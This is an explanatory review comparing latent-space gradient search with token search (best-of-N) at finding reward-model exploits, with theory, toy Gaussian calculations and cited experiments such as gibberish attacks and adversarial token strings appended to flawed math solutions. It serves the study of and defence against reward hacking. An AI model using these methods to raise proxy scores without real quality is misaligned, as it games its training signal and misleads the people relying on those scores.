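# Does optimizing hidden activations against a reward model find exploits faster than token search?

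## What are the two kinds of search, and when is a high reward an exploit?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a piece of text or an image with one number, an estimate of how much people would like it. Developers train reward models on human judgments, then use the scores in place of those judgments to fine-tune a chatbot, pick the best of several drafts, or steer an image generator partway through a picture. Because the score is only an estimate, a process that pushes it high enough may produce bad outputs that score well, which researchers call reward hacking.

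Token search raises the reward model's score by trying many finished outputs, or many choices of next word, and keeping the ones that score best. Latent search raises the score by adjusting the generator's hidden activations, usually by following the reward's gradient. Whether latent search finds the reward model's mistakes sooner is an open question, partly because the methods people compare tend to differ in several ways at once.

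### From a prompt to a token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose a user types "Name a yellow fruit." The model splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. In a model the size of Llama-3-8B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. The vector that one layer computes for one token position is called a hidden state.

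To predict the next token, the model needs only the final hidden vector at the last position. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models*, call this vector the pre-logit and write it z. The model multiplies z by a large matrix W and adds a bias b, which gives one score for every entry in the vocabulary. Those scores are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, turning the scores into probabilities:

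p = softmax(Wz + b)

If the logits are 5 for "Banana", 4 for "Lemon" and 2 for "The", and we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the probabilities are 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The program either draws a token at random from these probabilities (sampling) or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). It then appends the token to the prompt and runs the model again to get the next one.

Every step before the token is chosen is continuous, so a small change in z changes the probabilities only slightly. The chosen token, however, changes abruptly. If a change in z raises the logit of "Lemon" from 4 to 4.9, its probability rises from 26% to 46%, but greedy decoding still prints "Banana" and only switches to "Lemon" when the logit is slightly higher, such as 5.1.

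### How a reward model gets its score

Most reward models for text are language models with a different last layer. A small output layer replaces W and turns the hidden state of the response's last token into a single number instead of logits. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual design. Each training example contains a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a rater chose, and a response y⁻ that the rater rejected.

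The standard loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their scores r:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training minimizes the average negative logarithm of that probability over the dataset:

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

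When the two scores tie, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the pair's loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that adding the same constant to the score of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the loss. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and an answer that scores +10 on one question is not necessarily better than an answer that scores +4 on another.

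The training signal has a bigger gap outside the dataset. The loss has terms only for responses that appear in the pairs, so raising the score of a string that resembles none of them by fifty points would not change the loss. In practice such a score can't take just any value, because the same weights produce all the scores, but those weights were fitted to other text and no rater ever checked the result. Zhao calls the learned reward "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data" and treats reward hacking as a case of distribution shift, in which the optimizer reaches inputs whose scores the comparisons did not determine. Inputs unlike the examples a model trained on are called off-distribution.

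Errors also occur within the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Zhao gives the example of length. If raters often prefer detailed answers because the terse ones left out something important, the reward model may learn that long answers are good, and an optimizer can then pad. A search might find an error like this one, which occurs in ordinary text, or a different kind, such as an arbitrary score for a string that nobody would write.

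### When a high score is an exploit

The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and true quality is what that score should track. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between a proxy reward, which a program can compute, and a true or "gold" reward, which is often hidden. An exploit is an output or internal state whose proxy reward rises while its true quality stays flat or falls.

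A rise in reward is measured from a starting point, normally the generator's ordinary answer. Suppose that answer is "Banana" and it scores 3. A two-hundred-word essay on bananas that scores 6 but is no more helpful to the user is an exploit, and so is a line of gibberish that scores 12. "Banana, lemon or pineapple", which scores 4, may be a real improvement for a user who wanted a choice. The score rises in all three cases, so telling exploits from improvements takes a second measurement.

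Gibberish has earned high rewards in practice. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. They scrambled the attacker's output with a fixed shuffle of the vocabulary before passing it to the reward model. After training, the scrambled text averaged a score of +43.78, compared with +17.48 for reference answers from GPT-5.

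In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues also scored sequences of uniformly random tokens. These averaged −3.42, and none beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, so an input is not an exploit just because it is strange. The reward model's scores on unfamiliar inputs can be wrong in either direction, and it takes a search to find inputs whose unreliable scores are also high.

Researchers can measure true quality on a mathematics problem by checking the answer. For open-ended requests, they use a stronger reward model or another judge, such as GPT-4, which Kanai and colleagues used to compare pairs of responses. These judges may share weaknesses with the reward model being optimized, such as scoring long responses too highly. An exploit that scores well with both will be counted as an improvement, so counts of exploits that rely on a model judge are probably too low.

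Khalaf and colleagues use the idea to define reward hacking for a whole method instead of a single output. Their definition applies to a method with one adjustable parameter, such as the number of samples, where increasing the parameter raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence from the original model (a measure, in nats, of how far the distribution of outputs has moved). Reward hacking occurs if there is a value beyond which expected true reward falls while expected proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. They call this value the hacking threshold, and increasing the parameter past it is overoptimization.

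They also prove that, under certain conditions on the output distribution, expected true reward changes direction at most once. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then recover, or rise and then fall, which is hacking. Which of these happens depends on how the proxy and the true reward relate. The proof covers sampling methods such as best-of-N, but not gradient ascent on a hidden state.

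### The space searched and the information used

Best-of-N is the simplest token search. It draws N complete responses to the prompt without changing anything inside the generator, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score.

Gradient ascent on a hidden state is about as simple to write down. Start from a hidden state h. Compute the gradient of the reward with respect to h, which is the direction, in a space of several thousand dimensions, along which the reward climbs most steeply. Take a small step that way and repeat:

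h ← h + η ∇r(h)

Here η is the step size. The procedure needs a score that is differentiable with respect to h. RE-Control (Kong and colleagues, 2024) gets one by training a value function, a small network that predicts the finished response's reward from the hidden state. Kanai and colleagues report that collecting the training data took 349,000 prompts. A successor, *Pref-CTRL* (2026), keeps the same design, with 4,096-unit layers on top of the generator's last hidden state, and adds a training term that uses preferred and rejected responses.

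Best-of-N and gradient ascent differ in two ways. Best-of-N chooses among discrete candidates using only their scores, while gradient ascent moves through a continuous space using the direction in which the score increases. If gradient ascent finds exploits sooner, either difference could be the reason. Existing methods that change only one of the two can separate their effects.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses gradients to choose real tokens. The generator writes normally until its next-token probabilities spread out beyond a set threshold, a sign that several continuations are plausible. The program then represents each token of the draft as a vector with a single one and zeros elsewhere, and computes the gradient of the reward with respect to those vectors. This estimates how swapping in each token in the vocabulary would change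 the reward. The program inserts the most promising token, and the generator continues from there. The program repeats this a few times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

Kanai and colleagues do the reverse and search a continuous space without gradients. They add random Gaussian noise to the pre-logit at every position, generate a full response with that noise, and score the text. After each batch, they shift the center of the noise toward the perturbations with the highest rewards and repeat the process. Their main experiments used 32 rounds of 32 samples for each prompt.

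*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to search a continuous space. Its method starts from the logits of an ordinary response and updates them at all positions simultaneously, adding a little noise at each step. The updates aim to raise a weighted sum of the reward and the log-probability of the response under the original model. After a fixed number of steps, the method decodes the logits into text.

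| Space searched | Scores only | Gradients of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete: tokens or whole responses | Best-of-N (Khalaf and colleagues) | Inserted tokens chosen by gradient (Lin and Zhang) |
| Continuous: logits, pre-logits or hidden states | Random perturbation of pre-logits (Kanai and colleagues) | Gradient ascent on logits (Yuan and colleagues) or on hidden states (*Pref-CTRL*) |

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. Lin and Zhang's method uses gradients to propose tokens but picks the winning segment by score. Kanai and colleagues prove that with a single round, and with all the weight on the top-scoring sample, their method becomes best-of-N over noise-perturbed responses. This suggests that working in a continuous space need not, by itself, make a search behave very differently. The methods also vary in how strongly they keep the output near the original model.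 Yuan and colleagues use the log-probability term to do this, and Kanai and colleagues use a KL penalty, but plain gradient ascent has no such constraint. A comparison between any two methods may therefore partly reflect this difference.

Some papers have nearly all the results needed to fill the table. Lin and Zhang compared their method with best-of-N and Yuan and colleagues' method, using the same reward models, but they plotted reward against accuracy at increasing budgets only for their own method and best-of-N. Kanai and colleagues compared their method with best-of-N and RE-Control, but not with gradient-chosen tokens.

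### What the reward model takes as input

Best-of-N and the noise method of Kanai and colleagues both use the reward model to score finished text, although the noise method searches in pre-logit space. Any exploit they find is therefore a string of real tokens that a person could copy and submit again.

A gradient method may score inputs that aren't text. A reward model normally starts by looking up an embedding for each token, but a program can skip the lookup and supply a blend, called a soft token, such as 60% of the vector for "Banana" and 40% of the vector for "Lemon". The reward model still returns a number, even though no word has that embedding and no training pair contained a soft token. A value function's input is even further from text, since it is the generator's hidden state.

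Almost none of this continuous space corresponds to text. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window accepts a finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many hidden states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies activation steering, the practice of adding a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to change its behavior. It proves that a steered state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce. Even a vector built to force a match at one position gives a mismatch at the next.

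The theorem is about exact equality, which limits what we can conclude from it about exploits. A state that differs from a natural one in the tenth decimal place also matches no prompt, but a reward model would score the two almost identically. The theorem also doesn't rule out that a steered model prints a sentence that some prompt would also have produced. It does imply that an exploit in internal states need not correspond to any text. Only experiments can show how far such exploits lie from natural states.

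When a continuous search ends and the program has to print words, part of the reward may vanish. The discretization gap is the size of that loss:

gap = r(continuous solution) − r(the same solution as real tokens)

Suppose the generator's own answer scores 3, the optimized soft tokens score 9, and the text decoded from them scores 4. The search appeared to gain six points, but only one remained after decoding, a gap of 5. Whether the search found an exploit faster than best-of-N depends on which of the last two scores we use, and only the decoded text's score applies to text that a user would receive.

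Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran both versions against process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. They first optimized a single free vector appended to flawed solutions. Then, because "continuous embeddings do not appear in real-world settings", they optimized real tokens, starting from soft mixtures over the vocabulary and penalizing the entropy of each mixture. The penalty grew during the run and pushed each mixture toward one token, so little was lost when they replaced the mixtures with single tokens at the end.

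Another remedy is the straight-through estimator. The program feeds the reward model the single most likely token at each position, then computes the gradient as if it had supplied the soft mixture. Every score is then for real tokens, but the gradient is inexact and may point in a direction that no token swap can follow. Yuan and colleagues say that their method uses this estimator, but also that it feeds continuous logits to the reward model. Soft inputs like these would make the gradient exact and the score doubtful, because the reward model would be scoring a mixture instead of real tokens.

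Using a value function also makes a drop in score harder to interpret. If the value function rates a hidden state highly but the reward model gives the resulting text a poor score, the drop may come from discretization, from the value function's prediction error, or from both. Image generators have less of this problem because pixels are very nearly continuous, and a reward model that scores the finished picture scores almost exactly what the viewer sees.

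## Why would following a gradient leave the familiar region sooner than sampling?

Best-of-N chooses among responses sampled from the base model, and responses that the base model is unlikely to write rarely appear among those samples. A gradient points in whichever direction raises the score fastest, even if that leads to hidden states that the base model never produces. This is the usual reason for expecting latent search to reach the reward model's errors sooner. The argument holds in a simple case that we can work out by hand, but it depends on what "sooner" means and on leaving out a term that some gradient methods include.

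### Evaluations, compute and nats

The simplest measure of speed is the number of times a search queries the reward model. Best-of-1024 makes 1,024 queries, while twenty steps of gradient ascent make twenty. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure, counting one query for each response that an algorithm samples and scores.

Sampling needs many draws to find a rare response. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) notes that if each draw has a chance γ of being good, then (1/γ) log(1/ε) draws will include a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. For a 1% chance and 95% confidence, that is about 300 draws. The same formula applies to bad responses, so an exploit that the base model writes once in a million attempts takes about three million draws to find with 95% confidence.

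Compute is measured separately because some evaluations take more of it than others. A gradient step needs a backward pass through the network, which as a rule of thumb takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass that produced the score. Best-of-N needs no backward pass, but the generator has to write every candidate in full. Which search uses less compute depends on how long the responses are and whether the gradient method also rewrites the text at each step.

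KL divergence measures departure instead of effort. If a search turns the base model's distribution Q into a new distribution P, then

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[ log( P(y) / Q(y) ) ]

For best-of-N the calculation is short. Let u be the fraction of the base model's responses that score no higher than the winner. A single draw is equally likely to land at any u between 0 and 1, while the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density is log N + (N − 1)·E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/N, which gives

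KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 1024 the formula gives 5.93 nats, and each further doubling of N adds about 0.69. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. For example, if the base model has two equally likely answers, best-of-N can move at most log 2 = 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. The formula is close when repeats are unlikely. By their bound, if no single response has a probability above one in a billion, the error at N = 1024 is at most about 0.002 nats.

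The measures can rank the same methods differently. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), online reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights, uses much more KL than best-of-N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning improves and overoptimizes outputs more slowly per nat of KL than best-of-N.

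### A hidden state with two numbers

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hidden state has just two components, h1 and h2. Across the base model's ordinary outputs, they follow independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions centered on zero. The variance of h1 is 1 and the variance of h2 is 0.01, so h2 usually stays within about 0.2 of zero. True quality is h1, but the reward model's score is h1 + h2. Nobody would notice this error on ordinary outputs, because h2 accounts for only 1% of the variation in the score.

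Best-of-1024 picks the state with the highest score. The highest of 1,024 Gaussian draws averages about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, which here is a proxy reward of about 3.26. Of that, 3.23 comes from h1 and 0.03 from h2, so 99% of the gain is real.

Gradient ascent starts at (0, 0). The gradient of h1 + h2 is (1, 1) everywhere, so with a step size of 0.1, every step adds 0.1 to h1, 0.1 to h2 and 0.2 to the score. The score passes 3.26 on the seventeenth step, at about (1.63, 1.63). Half of this gain is false, and h2 is 16 standard deviations from its usual value.

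To put this departure in nats, we need a distribution, because the KL divergence of a single point from a Gaussian is infinite. Suppose instead that the search shifts the base model's whole cloud of states so that its center lies at (1.63, 1.63). The cost is half the squared distance, with each direction measured in its own standard deviations:

KL = ½ (1.63² / 1 + 1.63² / 0.01) ≈ 135 nats

Best-of-N would need about 10^59 draws before its formula gave the same number.

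| Search | Final (h1, h2) | Proxy reward | Real share of gain | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1024 (average) | (3.23, 0.03) | 3.26 | 99% | 5.93 |
| Plain gradient ascent, same reward | (1.63, 1.63) | 3.26 | 50% | 135 |
| Plain gradient ascent, same KL | (0.34, 0.34) | 0.69 | 50% | 5.93 |

The gradient uses far fewer evaluations than best-of-1024, 17 against 1,024, and its lead is even larger in collecting false reward. Its first step adds 0.1 of false reward, three times the total from best-of-1024. For best-of-N to collect 0.1, the winning sample's score would have to average about 10.1, which is ten standard deviations above the mean. A sample scores that high about once in 10^23 draws.

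Per nat of KL divergence, following the gradient raises the score less than sampling does but reaches the reward model's errors sooner. At 5.93 nats, the gradient has raised the score by only 0.69, but 0.34 of that gain is false, ten times the false gain from best-of-1024.

True quality rises in every row of the table, so none of these results is an exploit in the strict sense. An exploit does appear if we change true quality to h1 − h2², so that a large h2 does harm, and keep the same reward model. Along the gradient's path, true quality then peaks after five steps, returns to zero after ten and ends at about −1.03, while best-of-1024 still reaches about 3.22.

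### The directions that selection and gradients take

The same difference appears with any number of dimensions. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much the base model varies in each direction, and let the score be r = w·h for some vector of weights w. For Gaussian states with mean zero, the average state among those with a given score r is

E[h | r] = r · Σw / (wᵀΣw)

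Selecting samples by their score w·h moves the average hidden state along Σw, where Σ is the covariance of the base model's hidden states. Multiplying by Σ shrinks the directions in which the base model hardly varies. For example, if the variances are 1 and 0.01, w = (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.01). The gradient of w·h is w, which doesn't depend on Σ, so plain gradient ascent moves along w even in directions where the base model hardly varies.

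*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) analyzes best-of-N in a Gaussian setting like this one, where the learned reward agrees with the true reward on some directions and is wrong on the rest. The result implies that, for any N, the share of the gain that is real equals the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the learned reward. In the example, that share is 1/1.01.

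However, the 99% depends heavily on the invented numbers. If there were a hundred directions like h2 instead of one, their variances would add up to 1, so only half of best-of-N's gain would be real. Plain gradient ascent would do much worse, with only about 1% of its gain real, because it adds up squared weights without regard to variance.

The argument also requires w to have sizable weights in directions where the data barely vary, and ordinary training can leave them there. Yu and colleagues show that each training update to a linear network is built from the training inputs, so weights in directions those inputs never enter keep their random starting values. The same is true of a linear reward head trained on pairs of responses, unless something such as weight decay shrinks the unused weights. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*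 (2023) similarly proves that when the data lie in a flat subspace, a simple nonlinear network keeps a large gradient at right angles to it after training, and that this gradient is larger when the subspace has fewer dimensions.

Sampling stays closer to the familiar region because of the distribution it samples from. Kanai and colleagues sample pre-logit noise instead of ordinary responses. If the noise has the same variance in every direction, its covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix, so selecting among the perturbations moves the average along w, as a gradient would. Avoiding gradients would therefore not hold such a search back, though their KL penalty and the decoding into text might still do so.

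### Adding the base model to the objective

Plain gradient ascent ignores Σ only because its objective does. Suppose the search maximizes the reward plus a multiple β of the log-probability of the state under the base model. For a Gaussian, the log-probability is −½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant, so the gradient of the new objective is

w − β Σ⁻¹h

This is zero at h = Σw / β, so gradient ascent with small enough steps converges to a multiple of Σw, the same direction that selection takes. In the example, β = 0.309 gives (3.23, 0.03), the average result of best-of-1024. The proxy reward is again 3.26, with 99% of the gain real, and shifting the cloud there takes 5.28 nats, slightly less than best-of-1024. This search is still continuous and uses gradients, so the gap in the table came from the missing term and not from continuity alone.

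The extra term slows the search. A step size above about 0.065 now makes h2 oscillate ever more widely, and with a step size of 0.05 the search takes about 190 steps to come within 5% of its destination. That is still fewer than 1,024 evaluations, but after counting the backward passes, the saving in compute is modest.

Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, prove both halves of the argument for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. They assume that real data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. If the reward's gradient points out of that subspace, adding it directly to each denoising step carries the samples off the subspace. Their alternative is to predict the clean image from the noisy one, compute the reward of the prediction, and differentiate with respect to the noisy image. The resulting gradient always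 lies in the data subspace. When they repeat this procedure with a simplified denoiser, the average output converges close to the maximum of

f(x) − (λ/2) (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where f is the reward and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training data. For a linear reward, the maximum lies at μ + Σw/λ, the same direction again.

Diffusion models suit this approach because they learn the gradient of the data's log-probability during training. A language model gives the probability of text but not of a hidden state, so a search over hidden states has to estimate the gradient of the state's log-probability or limit the distance traveled in some other way. Yuan and colleagues search over logits, so they can use the probability of the text, and they also tested their method without it.

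A search over real tokens can also leave the familiar region. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) attacked the reward model Starling 7B-alpha with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which uses gradients to choose token swaps. The search had no term for plausibility. After 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens, the best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the base model's text. Its log-probability under the base model was about −1,340, which put it far off-distribution. If a generator wrote that sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched the base model, its KL divergence from the base model would be 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues note that keeping only high-scoring samples would raise the reward far more for the same KL.

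KL divergence from the base model limits how much reward any search can gain. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if high rewards are at least as rare under the base model as under a Gaussian with scale σ, the average reward can rise by at most σ√(2·KL). In the example, 5.93 nats could raise the reward by at most 3.46, so best-of-1024 is within 6% of the limit. Plain gradient ascent gained 3.26, although its KL divergence was large enough to allow a gain of 16.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that for Gaussian rewards with equal variance before and after the search, the best possible search reaches the limit exactly.

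True quality has a second ceiling, set by how much the reward model learned from people. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each response as having an independent Gaussian true reward, and prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where M is the number of human comparisons and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. Even with p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, the second term is only 13.3 nats, and moving further than that cannot raise the limit on true quality. The 135 nats in the example are ten times as many. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because independent rewards mean that comparing two responses reveals nothing about a third, whereas real reward models generalize.

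In experiments that used a large reward model in place of people, Aouad and colleagues found that the peak true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fit almost as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2% for the square root. They tested only best-of-N and reweighted samples, with at most 8,192 responses per prompt (about 8 nats), so the result is weak evidence about gradient searches that go much further.

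Regularization has also helped less in practice than the Gaussian case suggests. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the true reward.

### Errors among ordinary responses

The reward in the two-number example has a constant slope, but a real reward surface curves, so the gradient at one state may poorly predict the score a few steps away. A gradient search might then stall before it finds a high score, or turn toward an error that wasn't visible from the start. The example also has no discretization gap. In a real model, decoding (1.63, 1.63) into a token could remove the false reward.

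The example's largest omission is the reward model's mistakes about ordinary text, such as a preference for long answers. It puts all the error in a direction where the base model hardly varies, but sampling can run into these other mistakes without leaving the familiar region. In the example, best-of-N's true quality keeps rising however large N gets, while in experiments it often peaks and then falls.

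Huang and colleagues give a theory of this kind of error. Let ε² be the average squared difference between the learned and true rewards over the base model's own responses. Best-of-N makes each response at most N times as likely as it was under the base model, so the average error of the selected response is at most √(N·ε²). Suppose a reward model is right except for one response in 10,000, which it scores one point too high. Then ε = 0.01, and the bound is 0.01 for N = 1, 0.1 for N = 100 and 1 for N = 10,000, by which point the search has probably drawn the bad response. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss grows at about this rate.

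That worst-case bound is far above the actual error in the two-number example, where ε is 0.1. At N = 1024 the bound allows an error of 3.2, while the actual error is 0.03. The general form of the bound, which applies to plain gradient ascent, replaces N with a coverage coefficient, the average of P(y)/Q(y) over the outputs of the search. For the cloud shifted to (1.63, 1.63) this coefficient is about 10^117, so a reward model's accuracy on ordinary text gives no useful guarantee about its error there.

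The coverage coefficient also shows a weakness in KL penalties. The regularized gradient search used fewer nats than best-of-1024, but its coverage coefficient is about 38,000 rather than 512 because it relies more on very rare states. Huang and colleagues report that a KL penalty can fail to give the best possible guarantee no matter how strong it is. They instead penalize the chi-squared divergence, which is the coverage coefficient minus one, divided by two. For a fixed penalty, their guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of samples grows.

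How often very large errors occur also matters. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in a million gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with a heavy-tailed reward, a search can raise the average reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. A limit on KL divergence then gives no protection, whether the search uses samples or gradients.

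Selecting responses by score has this problem too. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, independent of true quality and sufficiently more extreme than it, the average true quality of the selected responses approaches the base model's average as the score threshold rises. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and true quality has no upper limit, that average rises without limit.

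Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails. They looked at 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. These samples are too small to reveal an error that occurs once in a million responses.

Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is Gaussian with variance 1. Responses within one unit of average quality get a random error with variance 4, and all others get none. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet a very high score is more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error than from an excellent response. As the threshold rises, the true quality of the selected responses therefore falls back to average. Best-of-N would find these high-scoring mediocre responses using only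 ordinary samples from the base model.

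## How does token search break reward models, and at what cost?

Best-of-N returns only responses sampled from the base model, so the exploits it finds are mostly ordinary-looking text that the reward model scores too highly. Other token searches optimize the reward more strongly, either by using the reward model's gradient to choose tokens or by retraining a generator until most of its outputs score well. Latent search would count as faster only if it found exploits with fewer reward evaluations, or less compute, than these methods.

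### Best-of-N on ordinary responses

The usual picture of overoptimization comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, and then optimized against the proxies. This let them measure the gold reward at every stage. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, they found that the gain in gold reward closely followed

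best-of-N: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α controls the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the proxy. Larger reward models delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

For best-of-N, the gain in true quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaks at N = 100, or about 3.6 nats, the formula puts the return to zero at about 14.5 nats, which would take roughly five million samples. On this curve, extra samples are wasted long before they make the output worse than an ordinary answer.

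The fall can come much sooner. Khalaf and colleagues give a toy example in which x is a response's percentile by proxy reward and its true quality is proportional to x¹²(1 − x). Quality is highest at about the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The expected true quality of best-of-N is then proportional to

N / ((N + 12)(N + 13))

If the best possible response has a quality of 1, a single sample averages 0.19. Quality peaks at 0.68, with N = 12 and N = 13 tied, then falls back to 0.19 at N = 156 and to 0.06 by N = 512. A curve of the 2022 form with the same peak would not return to its starting level until about N = 1,700.

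How soon best-of-N starts to fail depends on how common the misjudged responses are. In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and altered the proxy so that it ranked the top 5% in reverse order. From about N = 50, a tuned alternative earned around 10% more true reward than best-of-N. We would expect a difference at roughly that point, since 50 draws have a 92% chance of including at least one response from the top 5%.

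They also repeated the 2022 design with proxies whose errors came from training. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated 12,600 responses per prompt, enough for best-of-N to reach about 8.4 nats. The proxies had 44 million parameters and trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong.

As N increased, true reward rose and then fell with some proxies, and fell from the first extra sample with others. In a few runs, it stayed flat or declined before rising at large N. Reward hacking was more pronounced when the labels contained errors and when the proxy had less training data. So there is no single N at which best-of-N starts to do harm, even for one generator and one reward model design.

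### Stopping early or changing the score

Khalaf and colleagues propose a remedy called HedgeTune, which estimates the best N from a set of responses that have both proxy and true scores. It solves for the N at which another sample stops raising expected true reward. In the toy example, it finds the peak in true reward exactly, but it can't raise that peak, and it needs true scores for calibration.

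Another option is soft best-of-N, a less greedy method that draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the proxy reward. A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, while a large λ approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the runs with reward hacking, a well-chosen λ kept true reward close to its peak as N grew.

Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the hidden state at the reward model's tenth layer, using the base model's responses to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike those it trained on. The researchers subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward, so an unfamiliar response needs a higher original reward to be chosen.

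They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and N from 1 to 512. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512, both in percent.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

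With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K dropped by almost eight points at N = 512, where the KL divergence is at most 5.24 nats. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, best-of-512 lost nine-tenths of its peak accuracy. The penalty removed most of the loss on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard, and it raised the peak on all three benchmarks.

One GSM8K problem shows what best-of-N exploits here. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the question asks for the difference between Raymond and David. The reward model ranked one response first of 1,000. That response set out the problem in numbered steps, but it calculated Raymond's laundry as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's and got 50 instead of 100. It also left out the answer line the prompt required. With the penalty, it fell to 996th.

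On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better alone than with the reward (last column of the table), so choosing the most familiar response beat using the reward model. Some of that advantage may come from formatting. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the correct answer but not all present it in the required form, and that the penalty filters out badly formatted ones. The drop at large N may therefore reflect both worse reasoning and failure to follow the answer format.

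When Yu and colleagues trained the network to predict a random network's outputs instead of the reward model's hidden states, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% using the hidden states at the same penalty weight. The hidden states apparently contain information about unfamiliar responses that the reward model's final score does not reflect.

### Tokens chosen by gradient

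A search that uses the reward model's gradient doesn't rely on the base model to write an exploit. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on three process reward models, two from Skywork and one from Qwen. They took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and searched for one string of tokens that would raise the average score when added to all eight. The string didn't correct any of the reasoning, so any increase in score was unwarranted.

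The next table shows the average reward without the string and with strings of different lengths. The last column gives the result, without and then with the 100-token string, on eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems that were not used in the search.

| Process reward model | No string | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
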